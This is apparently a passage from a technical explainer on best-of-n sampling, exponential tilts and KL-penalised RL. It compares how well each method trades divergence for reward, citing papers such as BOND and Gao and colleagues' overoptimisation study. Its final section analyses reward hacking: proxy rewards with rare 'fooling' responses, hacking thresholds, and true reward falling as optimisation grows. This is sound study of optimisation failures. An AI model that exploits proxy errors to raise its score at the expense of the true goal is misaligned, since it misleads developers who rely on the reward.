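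That result depends on uniform rewards. For other distributions, *ExpBoN* (2026) adds random noise to the selection so that the resulting policy approaches a chosen tilt as n grows. The policy's expected reward falls short of the tilt's by at most the range of the rewards times a factor that shrinks exponentially with n.

Training a model to imitate best-of-n can avoid the repeated draws. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model to imitate its own best-of-8 responses, using the best and worst of each eight. They compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, and with a related method, IPO. At similar win rates, the imitation model kept its answers close to their original length, while DPO and IPO nearly doubled the length in some runs. The estimated KL did not reflect these differences in length.

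## When are best-of-n and the exponential tilt the same policy?

With continuous rewards, best-of-n is an exponential tilt by the logarithm of a response's quantile instead of by its reward, so the two policies are the same only when log-quantile is a straight-line function of reward. For very long responses, they also converge in a weaker, per-token sense if n grows exponentially with length.

### A tilt by log-quantile

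Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response with quantile u by n·u^(n−1), which can also be written as

π(y)/π_ref(y) = n · exp[(n − 1) · log u(y)]

Best-of-n is an exponential tilt of strength n − 1 with log u, the log-quantile, in place of the reward. No policy with the same KL divergence therefore has a higher expected log-quantile. A developer could train a model to imitate best-of-n by running KL-penalised RL on log u with a penalty coefficient of 1/(n − 1).

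The reward log u hardly distinguishes between good responses. A response at the 90th percentile scores only 0.105 below the maximum, while the median response scores 0.69 below it and the scores of the worst responses have no lower limit. Best-of-n therefore uses its divergence mostly to avoid poor responses.

### Rewards for which the match is exact

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, by Balasundaram and Rameshwar, gives the exact condition. If no two responses tie, best-of-n equals the reward tilt of strength β if and only if

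P(reward ≤ r) = exp[β(r − b)/(n − 1)] for r ≤ b

under the reference policy. This is an exponential distribution turned around. Rewards have a maximum b, are densest just below it, and thin out exponentially further down. If the average distance below b is c, then best-of-n is the tilt with β = (n − 1)/c, and this holds for every n. Its proxy gain is c(1 − 1/n), so best-of-10 already achieves 90% of the largest gain possible at any budget.

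Under such a distribution, most of the model's answers are close to the best possible, with a long tail of bad ones. Gaussian scores do not fit this pattern because they become rarer towards the top.

Best-of-n and the tilt can also match exactly when responses tie in reward, as with the pass/fail rewards in the previous section. With finitely many responses, one can also choose rewards that make best-of-n a tilt for a single value of n. In the three-response example, best-of-2 would be a tilt if B had a reward of 1.49 instead of 1, but for best-of-3 B would need a reward of 1.44.

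Balasundaram and Rameshwar also test how much it matters that real responses are discrete. They give d equally likely responses rewards that would make the match exact in the continuous case. For n ≥ 4, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilt is about n/[8(n − 2)d²]. With d = 100 and n = 10, this is 0.000016 nats, so any sizable mismatch must come from the shape of the reward distribution.

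### Long responses

Yang and colleagues study a model that writes m tokens, drawing each one independently from the same distribution. The reward is a sum over tokens, and n = exp(mδ), so the divergence of best-of-n is at most δ nats per token.

By Cramér's theorem, a reference response reaches an average reward of a per token with probability about exp(−m · I(a)). Among exp(mδ) responses, about exp(m[δ − I(a)]) are expected to do so. This number is very large if I(a) is below δ and negligible if I(a) is above it. The best response therefore almost always has an average reward close to the value of a where I(a) = δ, which is also the highest average achievable with a divergence of δ nats per token. By Gibbs conditioning, its tokens appear in nearly the same proportions as under the tilt.

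Since best-of-n earns almost the maximum reward for its budget, it must be close to the tilt. The theorem states this as

(1/m) · KL(best-of-n‖tilt) → 0 as m → ∞

The theorem shows only that the divergence per token vanishes, so the total divergence can still grow, as long as it does so more slowly than m. The paper's text makes the stronger claim that the total divergence is vanishingly small.

In this model it does grow. The refined version of Cramér's estimate, with its factor of 1/(βs√(2πm)), implies that for continuous token rewards the total is roughly

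½ log(2πmβ²s²) − 1.58

where s is the standard deviation of one token's reward under the tilt. The table shows the result for Gaussian token rewards and a budget of 0.01 nats per token.

| Tokens | Responses needed (n) | Total KL from the tilt | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22,026 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
| 2,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 1.2 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 2.0 | 0.0002 |

The theorem assumes that n grows exponentially with response length, so doubling the length squares n. If n stays fixed instead, the theorem is not very informative, because even best-of-n's per-token divergence from the reference policy tends to zero. In this model, the total reward becomes Gaussian as responses get longer, and the total divergence between best-of-100 and the tilt with the same expected reward stays at about 0.47 nats.

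Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to their Markov model, in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones and the reward is still a sum of local terms. The argument has the same steps, with Λ(β) replaced by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the model's matrix of transition probabilities times exp(βr). The derivative of this logarithm is the expected reward per token under the tilt. The divergence per token again tends to zero when n = exp(mδ).

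### Rare outcomes differ even in the limit

The probability of an unusually low reward is exponentially small in m under the tilt but doubly exponentially small under best-of-n, because best-of-n gives such a reward only if all exp(mδ) draws have one. An estimate in Balasundaram and Rameshwar's proof shows this difference, which rules out Yang and colleagues' conjecture that unusual rewards have the same exponential rates under both policies.

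The Gaussian example with 1,000 tokens shows the size of the difference. In standard deviations above the reference policy's mean, the tilt's total reward averages 4.47 and falls below 3 about 7% of the time, while best-of-22,026 falls below 3 about once in 10¹³ attempts. The tilt exceeds 6 about 6% of the time, and best-of-22,026 about twice in 100,000. If the most dangerous responses are those with extreme proxy scores, the two policies carry quite different risks, although they are nearly identical per token.

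### How well the assumptions fit real models

The assumption that tokens are independent is unrealistic. The Markov version is more realistic, since a language model generates each token from a limited context. But the theorem requires responses much longer than the time it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the process, and in a model that can attend to its whole response, that effect may never disappear. The process must also be able to return to every state, which rules out a token that permanently ends the text.

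The assumption about rewards is harder to defend. Balasundaram and Rameshwar point out that some objectives, such as penalties for repetition, are sums of local terms. But a typical reward model gives the whole response one score, which may depend on a single wrong step. When a checker marks a proof as pass or fail, the reward does not behave like a sum, however long the proof is.

Yang and colleagues also ran small numerical tests. With three possible tokens, ten tokens per response and n of about 3, the average token proportions under best-of-n were very close to the tilt's. They then drew random reference distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes and used the logarithm of a second random distribution as the reward. For every n up to 1,000, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilt was at most 0.01 nats. With fewer than ten outcomes, it was below 0.5 nats.

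The choice of reward may explain much of that agreement. If the entries of q come from uniform random numbers, their logarithms follow the reversed exponential distribution, for which best-of-n and the tilt match exactly. The test would then be weak evidence about what happens with a learned reward model.

The evidence that the two policies are nearly equal in practice therefore comes mostly from the distribution of scores on single responses. Where that distribution is roughly Gaussian, best-of-n achieves over 90% of the possible gain, and the theorems about long responses add little further evidence.

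### A bound for single responses

Mroueh gives a bound that does not require long responses. If rewards lie between −M and M and n = exp(K), the divergence of best-of-n from the tilt that spends K nats is at most

√(2π) · βM · [exp(2βM) − 1] · exp(−K/2)

Mroueh presents this as a finite-n counterpart of the result by Yang and colleagues. The last factor shrinks as the budget grows, but a larger budget also needs a larger β. The tilt changes no probability by more than a factor of exp(2βM), so K is at most 2βM. The bound is therefore never smaller than

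√(2π) · (K/2) · [exp(K/2) − exp(−K/2)]

which grows exponentially with K. At n = 10 it is at least 8.2 nats, although best-of-10 is at most 1.4 nats from the reference policy. The bound is valid but cannot prove convergence for any bounded reward.

Whether best-of-n converges to the tilt anyway depends on the distribution near the maximum reward b. Suppose the density there is proportional to b − r, so the share of responses that score above r is proportional to (b − r)². Near b, the log-ratio of best-of-n falls with the square of the distance from b, while the tilt's log-ratio falls linearly. A larger n moves both policies closer to b without changing these shapes, so the divergence of best-of-n from the tilt with the same KL settles at 0.066 nats, and its divergence from the tilt in Mroueh's bound settles at 0.41 nats.

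If the reward density just below b is positive and roughly constant, log-quantile is nearly linear in reward at the top, and best-of-n converges to the tilt with the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Even then, it stays 0.72 nats from the tilt in Mroueh's bound, because that tilt's KL from the reference is log n nats and best-of-n's is only about log n − 1.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, which Verdun and colleagues introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), makes a small change to the selection rule. It draws n responses and returns one at random, with probability proportional to exp(βr). This is the reference policy when β is 0, and it approaches ordinary best-of-n as β grows with n fixed. If β is fixed and n grows instead, it converges to the tilt for any bounded reward.

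The reason is visible in the probability of returning a given response y, which is

π_ref(y) · exp(βr(y)) · E[1/A]

where A is the average of exp(βr) over y and n − 1 other draws. As n grows, A approaches Z(β), and the expression becomes the formula for the tilt.

Verdun and colleagues prove that

KL(tilt‖soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + V/n)

where V is the variance of exp(βr) under the reference policy divided by the square of its mean. The bound falls in proportion to 1/n. For the three-response example with β = 1, V is 0.75, so the divergence is at most 0.072 nats with 10 draws and 0.0075 with 100. V is also the chi-squared divergence of the tilt from the reference policy, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses to measure coverage, meaning how well the reference policy already covers the high-reward responses.

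The paper also states a lower bound that would make 1/n the best possible rate, but a direct calculation contradicts it. With a pass/fail reward, a reference pass rate of 50% and β = 1, the tilt passes 73.1% of the time, soft best-of-4 passes 67.8% and soft best-of-8 passes 70.6%. Doubling n roughly halves the gap to the tilt, so the divergence falls about fourfold, from 0.0066 to 0.0015 nats. The true rate is closer to 1/n², because random errors in A largely cancel over many runs.

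Soft best-of-n helps most when the top rewards are far apart. In one of the paper's examples, three responses have reference probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 returns the middle response more than half the time. Its expected reward is 0.42 at a divergence of 1.23 nats, while the tilt with the same divergence reaches 0.53. Soft best-of-n can approach 0.53, but needs more draws. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper guarantees a divergence of at most ε if the strength β is at most log(1 + 4nε), which grows only logarithmically with n.

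Aouad and colleagues used the same weights to approximate the tilt from a pool of samples, so they could check whether their best-of-n results depended on the selection method.

### Why a tilt of K nats takes about exp(K) samples

A method that picks one of n reference responses can return y only if y is among the draws. The chance of this is at most n · π_ref(y), so the density ratio is at most n and the KL divergence is at most log n, whatever the selection rule. A KL divergence of K nats therefore requires at least exp(K) draws. If the number of draws varies, its average must be at least exp(K).

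Best-of-n may need many more draws to approximate the tilt well than to reach a divergence of K nats. The log of the density ratio between the tilt and the base policy averages K over the tilt's responses, but it varies between responses. With Gaussian rewards, its standard deviation is √(2K), and half of the tilt's responses have a density ratio above exp(K). At 10 nats, exp(K) is about 22,000, but covering responses one standard deviation above the average takes about 1.9 million draws. The bound for soft best-of-n becomes useful only when n is well above exp(2K), which is about 485 million. For long responses with additive rewards, K grows in proportion to the length m, while the standard deviation grows only as √m, so exp(K) gives the right exponent per token.

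An exact sampler needs at least as many draws, on average, as the tilt's largest density ratio. Rejection sampling is exact and achieves this minimum if the highest reward, r_max, is known. It draws responses one at a time and accepts each with probability exp[β(r − r_max)]. In the three-response example with β = 1, it always accepts C, accepts B 37% of the time and A 14% of the time, and needs 2.65 draws on average. Gaussian rewards have no maximum, so no exact sampler of this kind has a finite average number of draws.

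### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues' Best-of-Poisson method sets n to one plus a Poisson random number with mean μ. It comes very close to the tilt when rewards are uniformly distributed.

To see why it works, recall that the best of n draws has a quantile below u with probability uⁿ. Averaging over the random n gives u · exp[−μ(1 − u)], and differentiating gives the density ratio

(1 + μu) · exp[μ(u − 1)]

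The exponential factor is a tilt in u of strength μ. The factor 1 + μu, which comes from the extra draw that guarantees at least one response, causes the small loss.

Redrawing the Poisson number whenever it is zero, instead of adding one to it, removes that loss. The density ratio is then μ · exp(μu)/(exp(μ) − 1), which is exactly the tilt in u. The average number of draws is μ/(1 − exp(−μ)), which equals the tilt's largest density ratio, so no exact sampler can use fewer draws on average.

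Both versions tilt by quantile, so they are near-optimal or optimal for win rate but not for raw scores. Drawing n from a different distribution can sometimes reproduce a tilt in the raw scores. For exponential rewards with mean 1 and β = 0.5, n would be 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/8, but very large values would be likely enough to make its mean infinite.

### Selecting tokens instead of whole responses

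The number of draws needed grows exponentially with response length because best-of-n generates whole responses before choosing among them. If tokens are independent and the reward is a sum over tokens, tilting each token separately gives the same distribution as tilting the whole response. Verdun and colleagues show that the number of draws per token then does not grow exponentially with length.

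In the Gaussian example with 1,000 tokens and 0.01 nats per token, suppose one applies soft best-of-100 to every token. By the bound above, the result is within about 0.2 nats of the tilt over the whole response, and it takes 100,000 token draws. Best-of-22,026 generates 22 million tokens and ends up 0.93 nats away. (The two figures measure KL in opposite directions, so they are only roughly comparable.)

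This saving requires a reward for each token, and the reward model must run at every step. Verdun and colleagues concede that real tokens are not independent and that their rewards are almost certainly not additive. They suggest that reasoning tasks fit better, because some reward models score each step of a solution. A developer could then select among candidate steps, which are much shorter than whole responses. The result would still differ from the tilt whenever a step's score does not reflect its effect on later steps.

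## How close does RL with a KL penalty come to the limit?

If training solved the penalised problem perfectly, the result would be an exponential tilt, and RL would lie on the frontier. Real training runs usually fall short. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) estimated the frontier from samples of the original model and compared four methods with it. Best-of-n was on or near the frontier for every n, while PPO, DPO and GRPO were substantially below it at every KL tested. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which developers widely use to train reasoning models, is a variant of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

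With about 1,000 responses per prompt, the frontier estimate cannot extend beyond 6.9 nats and tends to be too low near that point. Underestimating the frontier makes RL look closer to the limit than it is, so this error cannot explain the gap.

The paper attributes the gap to a structural limitation of these RL methods. But it also cites work that closed the gap between RL and best-of-n by recalibrating the reward, which suggests that the limitation is not inherent to RL. The early sentiment experiment by Ziegler and colleagues also suggests this, since longer training closed most of the gap to their estimated optimum.

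### PPO and best-of-n in 2022

In the best-known comparison of the two methods, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with PPO and ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 draws. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward. They calculated best-of-n's KL with the standard formula, which gives an upper bound, so the true difference was at least as large.

The PPO runs in this comparison had no KL penalty. PPO limits each update, which slows the growth of KL, but this keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself, not to the original model. The comparison therefore shows how inefficient PPO was without a penalty, and is weaker evidence about RL with one.

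KL grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps. Gao and colleagues explain that each step changes the policy left by the previous one, whereas best-of-n searches close to the original model and its KL grows only with log n.

A policy can stay on the frontier while its KL grows quadratically during training. When the reward is Gaussian, the KL of a tilt grows with the square of its strength β, so this would happen if every training step increased β by the same amount.

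An idealised algorithm called the natural policy gradient can reach the limit without a KL penalty. It measures the size of an update by the change in the policy's probabilities instead of the change in its weights. With exact gradients and a policy that can represent any distribution, each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(ηr), up to normalisation, where η is the step size. After t steps the policy is the tilt with β = ηt, so stopping when the KL reaches K gives the best policy for that budget. Real training departs from these ideal conditions, so it gains less proxy reward for the same KL.

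### What the penalty changes

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient. Adding a penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL but left the gold reward unchanged. For the gold reward, adding a penalty was like stopping an unpenalised run earlier. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, which were mostly PPO's defaults.

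A plausible reason for the higher proxy reward is that the penalty discourages changes that increase KL without changing the reward. Such changes lower the penalized objective but have no effect on the unpenalized one, so optimizing the reward alone does not push the policy to reverse them.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports a similar effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on mathematics problems. With a stronger penalty, the model reached the same training reward at a lower KL. The paper's runs with a faulty implementation of the penalty, which does not restrain KL, were the least efficient, whatever the coefficient.

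### Where the extra divergence goes

The KL between any policy and the reference is the KL between their reward distributions plus the average KL between them among responses with the same reward. The second term is zero for a tilt. With a pass/fail reward, all wasted divergence is in the second term, because every policy with the same pass rate has the same reward distribution.

A toy example in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows how far a policy's KL can exceed the minimum that its pass rate requires. The reference policy has five possible responses, three of them correct, and passes half the time. The table compares the KL of two other policies with the minimum for their pass rates.

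| Policy | Pass rate | KL (nats) | Least KL for that pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the correct answers in their original proportions | 93% | 0.441 | 0.440 |
| Gives one correct answer 88% of the time | 98% | 1.223 | 0.595 |

The policy that favours a single answer uses twice as much KL as necessary, but it has the higher penalised objective whenever the penalty coefficient is below 0.064. If training could reach only these two policies, maximising the objective at a coefficient of 0.05 would therefore produce the single-answer policy.

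A neural network cannot represent every distribution. Among those it can represent, the one with the smallest KL from the tilt has the highest penalised objective. When the coefficient is small, the tilt gives wrong answers almost no probability, so a policy that still produces some of them has a large KL from it. Training then favours a higher pass rate even if the policy loses much of its variety. Dymetman supports this with theory and a small experiment, but whether it explains much of the waste in large models is still a conjecture.

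Dymetman cites several studies in which RL made large models more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, sometimes less likely than the original model. A tilt could not cause this decline, because it would raise the pass rate on every problem that the original model sometimes solves. These models must therefore be off the frontier on some problems, though we can't tell why from the decline alone.

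Noisy gradients are another likely source of waste. Training estimates each update from a limited sample of responses, and the random errors move the weights in directions that need not increase the reward. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence. Its method trains a model to improve on an "anchor", an earlier version of the model that is updated as training proceeds. In one run on Gemma 7B, they replaced the anchor with the current model every 50 steps. In another, the anchor was a moving average of the model's weights. Reward rose equally fast in both runs, but KL was significantly lower with the moving average, so some of the divergence in the first run was avoidable. Sessa and colleagues suggest that averaging reduces variance, but the test does not isolate noise as the cause.

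Even with exact gradients, training can use more KL than its gain requires. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. Ordinary gradient ascent changes each score in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage in reward. In the running three-response example, the first small steps would use about 6% more KL than a tilt with the same gain. The excess can be larger when equally good responses have very different probabilities.

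Shared weights may add to the problem. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the same weights determine a model's responses to many prompts, so an update has to fit all of them at once. The best policy for an average budget has the same tilt strength on every prompt, and shared weights may make that impossible. The paper makes this point about coupling in general and does not measure its effect on KL.

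Unfinished optimisation has been shown to contribute to the gap from the frontier in at least one case, the short passages in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment. The choice of algorithm may matter less. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compared PPO with an algorithm that learns the value of each possible next token. The two reached very similar rewards at the same KL on both datasets, even though the settings had been tuned for PPO. This fits a cause common to both algorithms, such as noise or the limits of the model, but it doesn't show how far either was from the frontier.

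### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Several methods avoid best-of-n's repeated draws by training a model to produce the same distribution in a single attempt.

The obvious approach, fine-tuning the model on best-of-n responses, has worked poorly. Gui and colleagues observed only marginal improvement over the reference model, and Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, could not get a good trade-off between reward and KL this way.

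Amini and colleagues instead minimise the KL of the trained policy from the best-of-n policy, which is nearly the same as KL-penalised RL with the log-quantile as the reward. Training can use ordinary PPO, and a larger n requires no extra samples because n is only a setting in the objective. The main extra work is estimating quantiles, for which they scored up to a few hundred reference responses per prompt before training.

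The experiment tested the method on a small GPT-2 model that wrote film reviews, with a classifier's probability of positive sentiment as the reward. Models were fine-tuned with different amounts of regularisation, and the table shows what share of the Pareto-optimal models came from each method.

| Method | Win rate against KL | Average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
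| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Best-of-n itself performed better than any of the fine-tuned models. PPO's low share for win rate is partly because it was trained to increase average reward instead. Its share for average reward is more informative, because a perfectly trained PPO policy would lie on the frontier for average reward, where no method could beat it. Imitating best-of-n used the same RL algorithm but produced more of the Pareto-optimal models, so PPO must have fallen short of its own optimum. The shares do not show by how much, and they also depend on how many models each method contributed.

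BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, trains on the best and worst of n responses. Under best-of-n, the log of the density ratio is higher for the best response than for the worst by an average of

(n − 1) · [1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)]

which is 18.1 for n = 8. One part of the loss trains the model to match this difference. Used alone, it lets the model reduce the probability of both responses, provided the worst one falls further. In practice, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. A second term prevents this by raising the probability of the best response.

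On dialogue and summarisation, BoNBoN had a much better trade-off between win rate and estimated KL than DPO or IPO. The comparison did not include PPO. In a sentiment test by Amini and colleagues, DPO ranked above BoNBoN, so BoNBoN's advantage may depend on the task or the training settings.

BOND, the method with the moving anchor, imitates best-of-2 repeatedly. Taking the best of two responses from a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to best-of-4, and ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024. Each later round adds about log 2 (0.69 nats) to the KL, so the KL should grow roughly linearly, as Sessa and colleagues observed. The loss combines both directions of KL between the trained policy and best-of-2, because one direction alone tends to spread the policy too widely and the other alone tends to make it collapse.

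Sessa and colleagues compared BOND with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, on Gemma 7B. They ran REINFORCE with KL penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and BOND achieved a higher reward at a given KL. The comparison did not include PPO. Google used BOND to train several of its open-weight models, including Gemma 1.1.

A moving reference can also make a method look more efficient than it is. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) penalises KL from a blend of the original and current policies, and reports higher rewards at lower KL than methods with a fixed reference. But it plots its own method's KL from the blend and the other methods' KL from the original model. A policy is usually closer to a reference that moves with it than to a fixed one, so the curves don't show that the new method is closer to the frontier.

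### Reasoning models trained without a penalty

Several recent methods for training reasoning models have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for large-scale RL, omits it on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can diverge significantly from the original, so the restriction is unnecessary. Its reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets the penalty's coefficient to zero, following recent practice. The regret-optimisation method described above omits the penalty even with a learned reward model.

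Models that diverge a long way may not need to. Even on a problem that the reference policy solves once in a thousand attempts, divergence beyond 6.9 nats adds no reward. The extra divergence may still be useful, because a model that learns a better general approach may have to change its responses to many problems by more than the minimum. The frontier for a single prompt does not account for this.

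Dymetman points out that when rewards are pass/fail and there is no KL penalty, every policy that always passes gets the same score, whether it gives many correct answers or only one. Even a very small penalty breaks the tie in favour of the policy with the least KL, which keeps the correct answers in their original proportions.

Two policies that always pass can have very different KL divergences from the reference policy. If the reference policy passes half the time, restricting it to correct answers gives a KL of 0.69 nats. Always giving one particular 1,000-token solution would give a KL of about 105 nats if the reference policy assigned each token a probability of 0.9. A pass/fail reward alone does not favor the policy with the lower KL.

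Experiments on removing the penalty have had mixed results. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without it and found relatively small differences across five mathematics benchmarks. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training on questions about spatial relations easily collapsed without a penalty, and suggests that the nature of the task may be responsible. A coefficient of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent the collapse.

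With such a small coefficient, 100 nats of divergence would lower the objective by only 0.01, so the penalty hardly changes which policy is best. It probably helped by making training more stable, but a developer could not rely on it to keep the policy within a modest divergence budget.

Removing the penalty may also damage abilities that a benchmark of the trained skill does not measure. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to be safe, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems without a KL penalty. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL from the safety-trained model increased. At around 0.3 nats per token, or 60 nats over a 200-token answer, helpfulness had nearly collapsed, although larger models held up better. The experiments tested later fine-tuning, so they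 are only indirect evidence about reasoning RL without a penalty.

A developer who drops the penalty can still track the divergence. The regret-optimisation method, for example, measures KL from the original model throughout training and hedges more against errors in the reward model as the divergence grows.

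## What happens to the true reward as the budget grows?

Under the tilted policies, the true reward rises with the budget as long as higher proxy scores are correlated with higher true rewards among the current policy's responses. Once that correlation reverses, increasing the budget further lowers the true reward, although the proxy reward still rises. Experiments with learned reward models usually show the true reward rising and then falling, but an imperfect proxy need not cause a fall.

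### The covariance formula

Let v be the true reward, and let E_β be the average under the tilt of strength β. When β increases slightly, the logarithm of each response's probability changes at the rate

d log π_β(y)/dβ = r(y) − E_β[r]

Responses that score above the policy's current average become more likely, and the others become less likely. Multiplying by π_β(y)·v(y) and summing over responses gives

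dE_β[v]/dβ = Cov_β(v, r)

The true reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy under the current tilt. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this identity to state when the two rewards stop rising together. The proxy reward always rises, because its covariance with itself is a variance, but the true reward stalls where its covariance with the proxy is zero and falls where that covariance is negative.

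The divergence grows at a rate of β times the variance of the proxy, so the change per nat is

dE_β[v]/dK = (1/β) · Cov_β(v, r)/Var_β(r)

The first factor is the proxy reward gained per nat of divergence. The second is the slope of the best-fit line that predicts true reward from proxy reward across the policy's current responses. If the slope is 0.5, the next small gain in proxy reward raises true reward by half as much.

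For a small budget K, the true gain can be estimated from the covariance between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. It is about ρσ_v√(2K), where σ_v is the standard deviation of the true reward and ρ is its correlation with the proxy. A developer can estimate both from samples from that policy. At larger budgets, the covariance depends on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, and these samples may contain none of them.

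### Errors that never cause a decline

Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an error, r = v + e, and the error is independent of the true reward under the reference policy. Since exp(βr) is exp(βv) times exp(βe), the tilt reweights v and e separately, and they remain independent. The covariance of v with r is then the variance of v, which cannot be negative, so the average true reward never falls as the budget grows. This argument requires the average of exp(βe) to be finite, which rules out heavy-tailed errors.

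The divergence also splits into two parts, one spent on raising v and the other on raising e. If v and e are both Gaussian, with variances σ_v² and σ_e², the true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain at every budget:

true gain = proxy gain · σ_v²/(σ_v² + σ_e²)

With equal variances, half of the divergence budget goes into selecting favourable errors. If σ_v is 1 and the budget is 2 nats, the proxy gain is 2.83 and the true gain is 1.41. Tilting the policy by the true reward itself would give a true gain of 2. More generally, if v and r are jointly Gaussian with positive correlation ρ, the true gain is ρ times the largest true gain possible for the budget.

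Gao and colleagues prove that in this Gaussian model, a response's expected true reward is a linear function of its proxy score. Best-of-n selects responses by proxy score alone, so the fixed share applies to it too.

Other errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. The constant doesn't change how responses are ranked, so best-of-n returns the same responses as it would with the true reward.

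If the proxy is never wrong by more than δ, the true gain differs from the proxy gain by at most 2δ, whatever the budget, even if the error varies between responses. Mroueh gives a tighter bound for best-of-n, which is 2δ times the largest change in probability that best-of-n causes for any set of responses. A small average error doesn't limit the gap in this way, because a policy can concentrate on the responses where the error is largest.

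### One response in 10,000

Suppose almost all of the reference policy's responses have equal proxy and true rewards, drawn from a standard Gaussian, but one response in 10,000 has a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of −5. Under the reference policy, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.994, and a sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none of these exceptions.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Share of fooling responses | Proxy gain | True gain |
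|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, β = 1.11 | 0.8 | 4.0% | 1.31 | 0.86 |
| Tilt, β = 1.50 | 2.3 | 20.8% | 2.44 | 0.15 |
| Best-of-26 | 2.3 | 0.3% | 1.99 | 1.96 |
| Tilt, β = 1.84 | 5.0 | 53.4% | 4.06 | −1.81 |
| Best-of-400 | 5.0 | 3.9% | 3.09 | 2.66 |

Under the tilt, the true gain peaks at 0.87 when the budget is about 0.7 nats. The covariance turns negative at that point, where fooling responses make up only 3.3% of the output. The small-budget formula instead predicts that the true gain keeps rising, from 1.25 at 0.8 nats to 2.13 at 2.3 nats.

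Best-of-26 has the same KL divergence as the tilt with β = 1.5. It achieves 82% of the tilt's proxy gain but 13 times its true gain. The tilt multiplies the fooling response's probability by about 2,080, whereas best-of-26 can multiply any response's probability by at most 26. The policy with the largest proxy gain for a given KL divergence can therefore have a smaller true gain than another policy with the same divergence.

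The tilt still does worse on true reward when the two methods are compared at the same proxy gain. It reaches a proxy gain of 1.99 with 1.65 nats, while the other method needs 2.3, but its true gain at that point is only 0.54. The tilt needs fewer nats because it uses the fooling response, which raises the average score with little divergence.

Best-of-n is a tilt by log-quantile, so the covariance formula also applies, with log u in place of r. The fooling response's log-quantile is hardly higher than that of an ordinary response in the top 1%, so the damage comes later. But the true gain still peaks at about 400 draws, and with 10,000 draws best-of-n returns the fooling response 63% of the time, for a true gain of −1.7.

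The example favours best-of-n because the proxy's worst error occurs at its highest score. If the highest scores were accurate, the tilt would gain more true reward than best-of-n, as well as more proxy reward. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how reliable the highest scores are.

### Other shapes

Khalaf and colleagues show that as optimisation gets stronger, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the peak in the rise-then-fall case the hacking threshold. For best-of-n, this threshold is the n at which true reward and log-quantile have zero covariance.

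Their theorem that the curve changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward is too broad. Suppose four groups of responses have proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities proportional to exp(−2r²), where r is the proxy reward. The expected true reward under the tilt is 0.12 at β = 0, 0.79 at β = 4, 0.21 at β = 8 and 0.88 at β = 12. The conclusion holds if the average true reward, as a function of the proxy score, changes direction at most once. In general, the expected true reward may recover after a decline and then decline again.

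### The gold-reward curves

In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward first rose and then fell under both best-of-n and RL. With d = √KL, and with a and b as fitted constants, they summarised the results in two formulas:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(a − b·d)

RL: gold gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constants differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve.

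| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL at the peak | a²/(4b²) | exp(2a/b − 2) |
| Gold gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.

The curves are fairly flat near the top. At half the peak KL, best-of-n has 91% of its maximum gold gain and RL has 95%. At twice the peak KL, best-of-n has 83% and RL has 92%.

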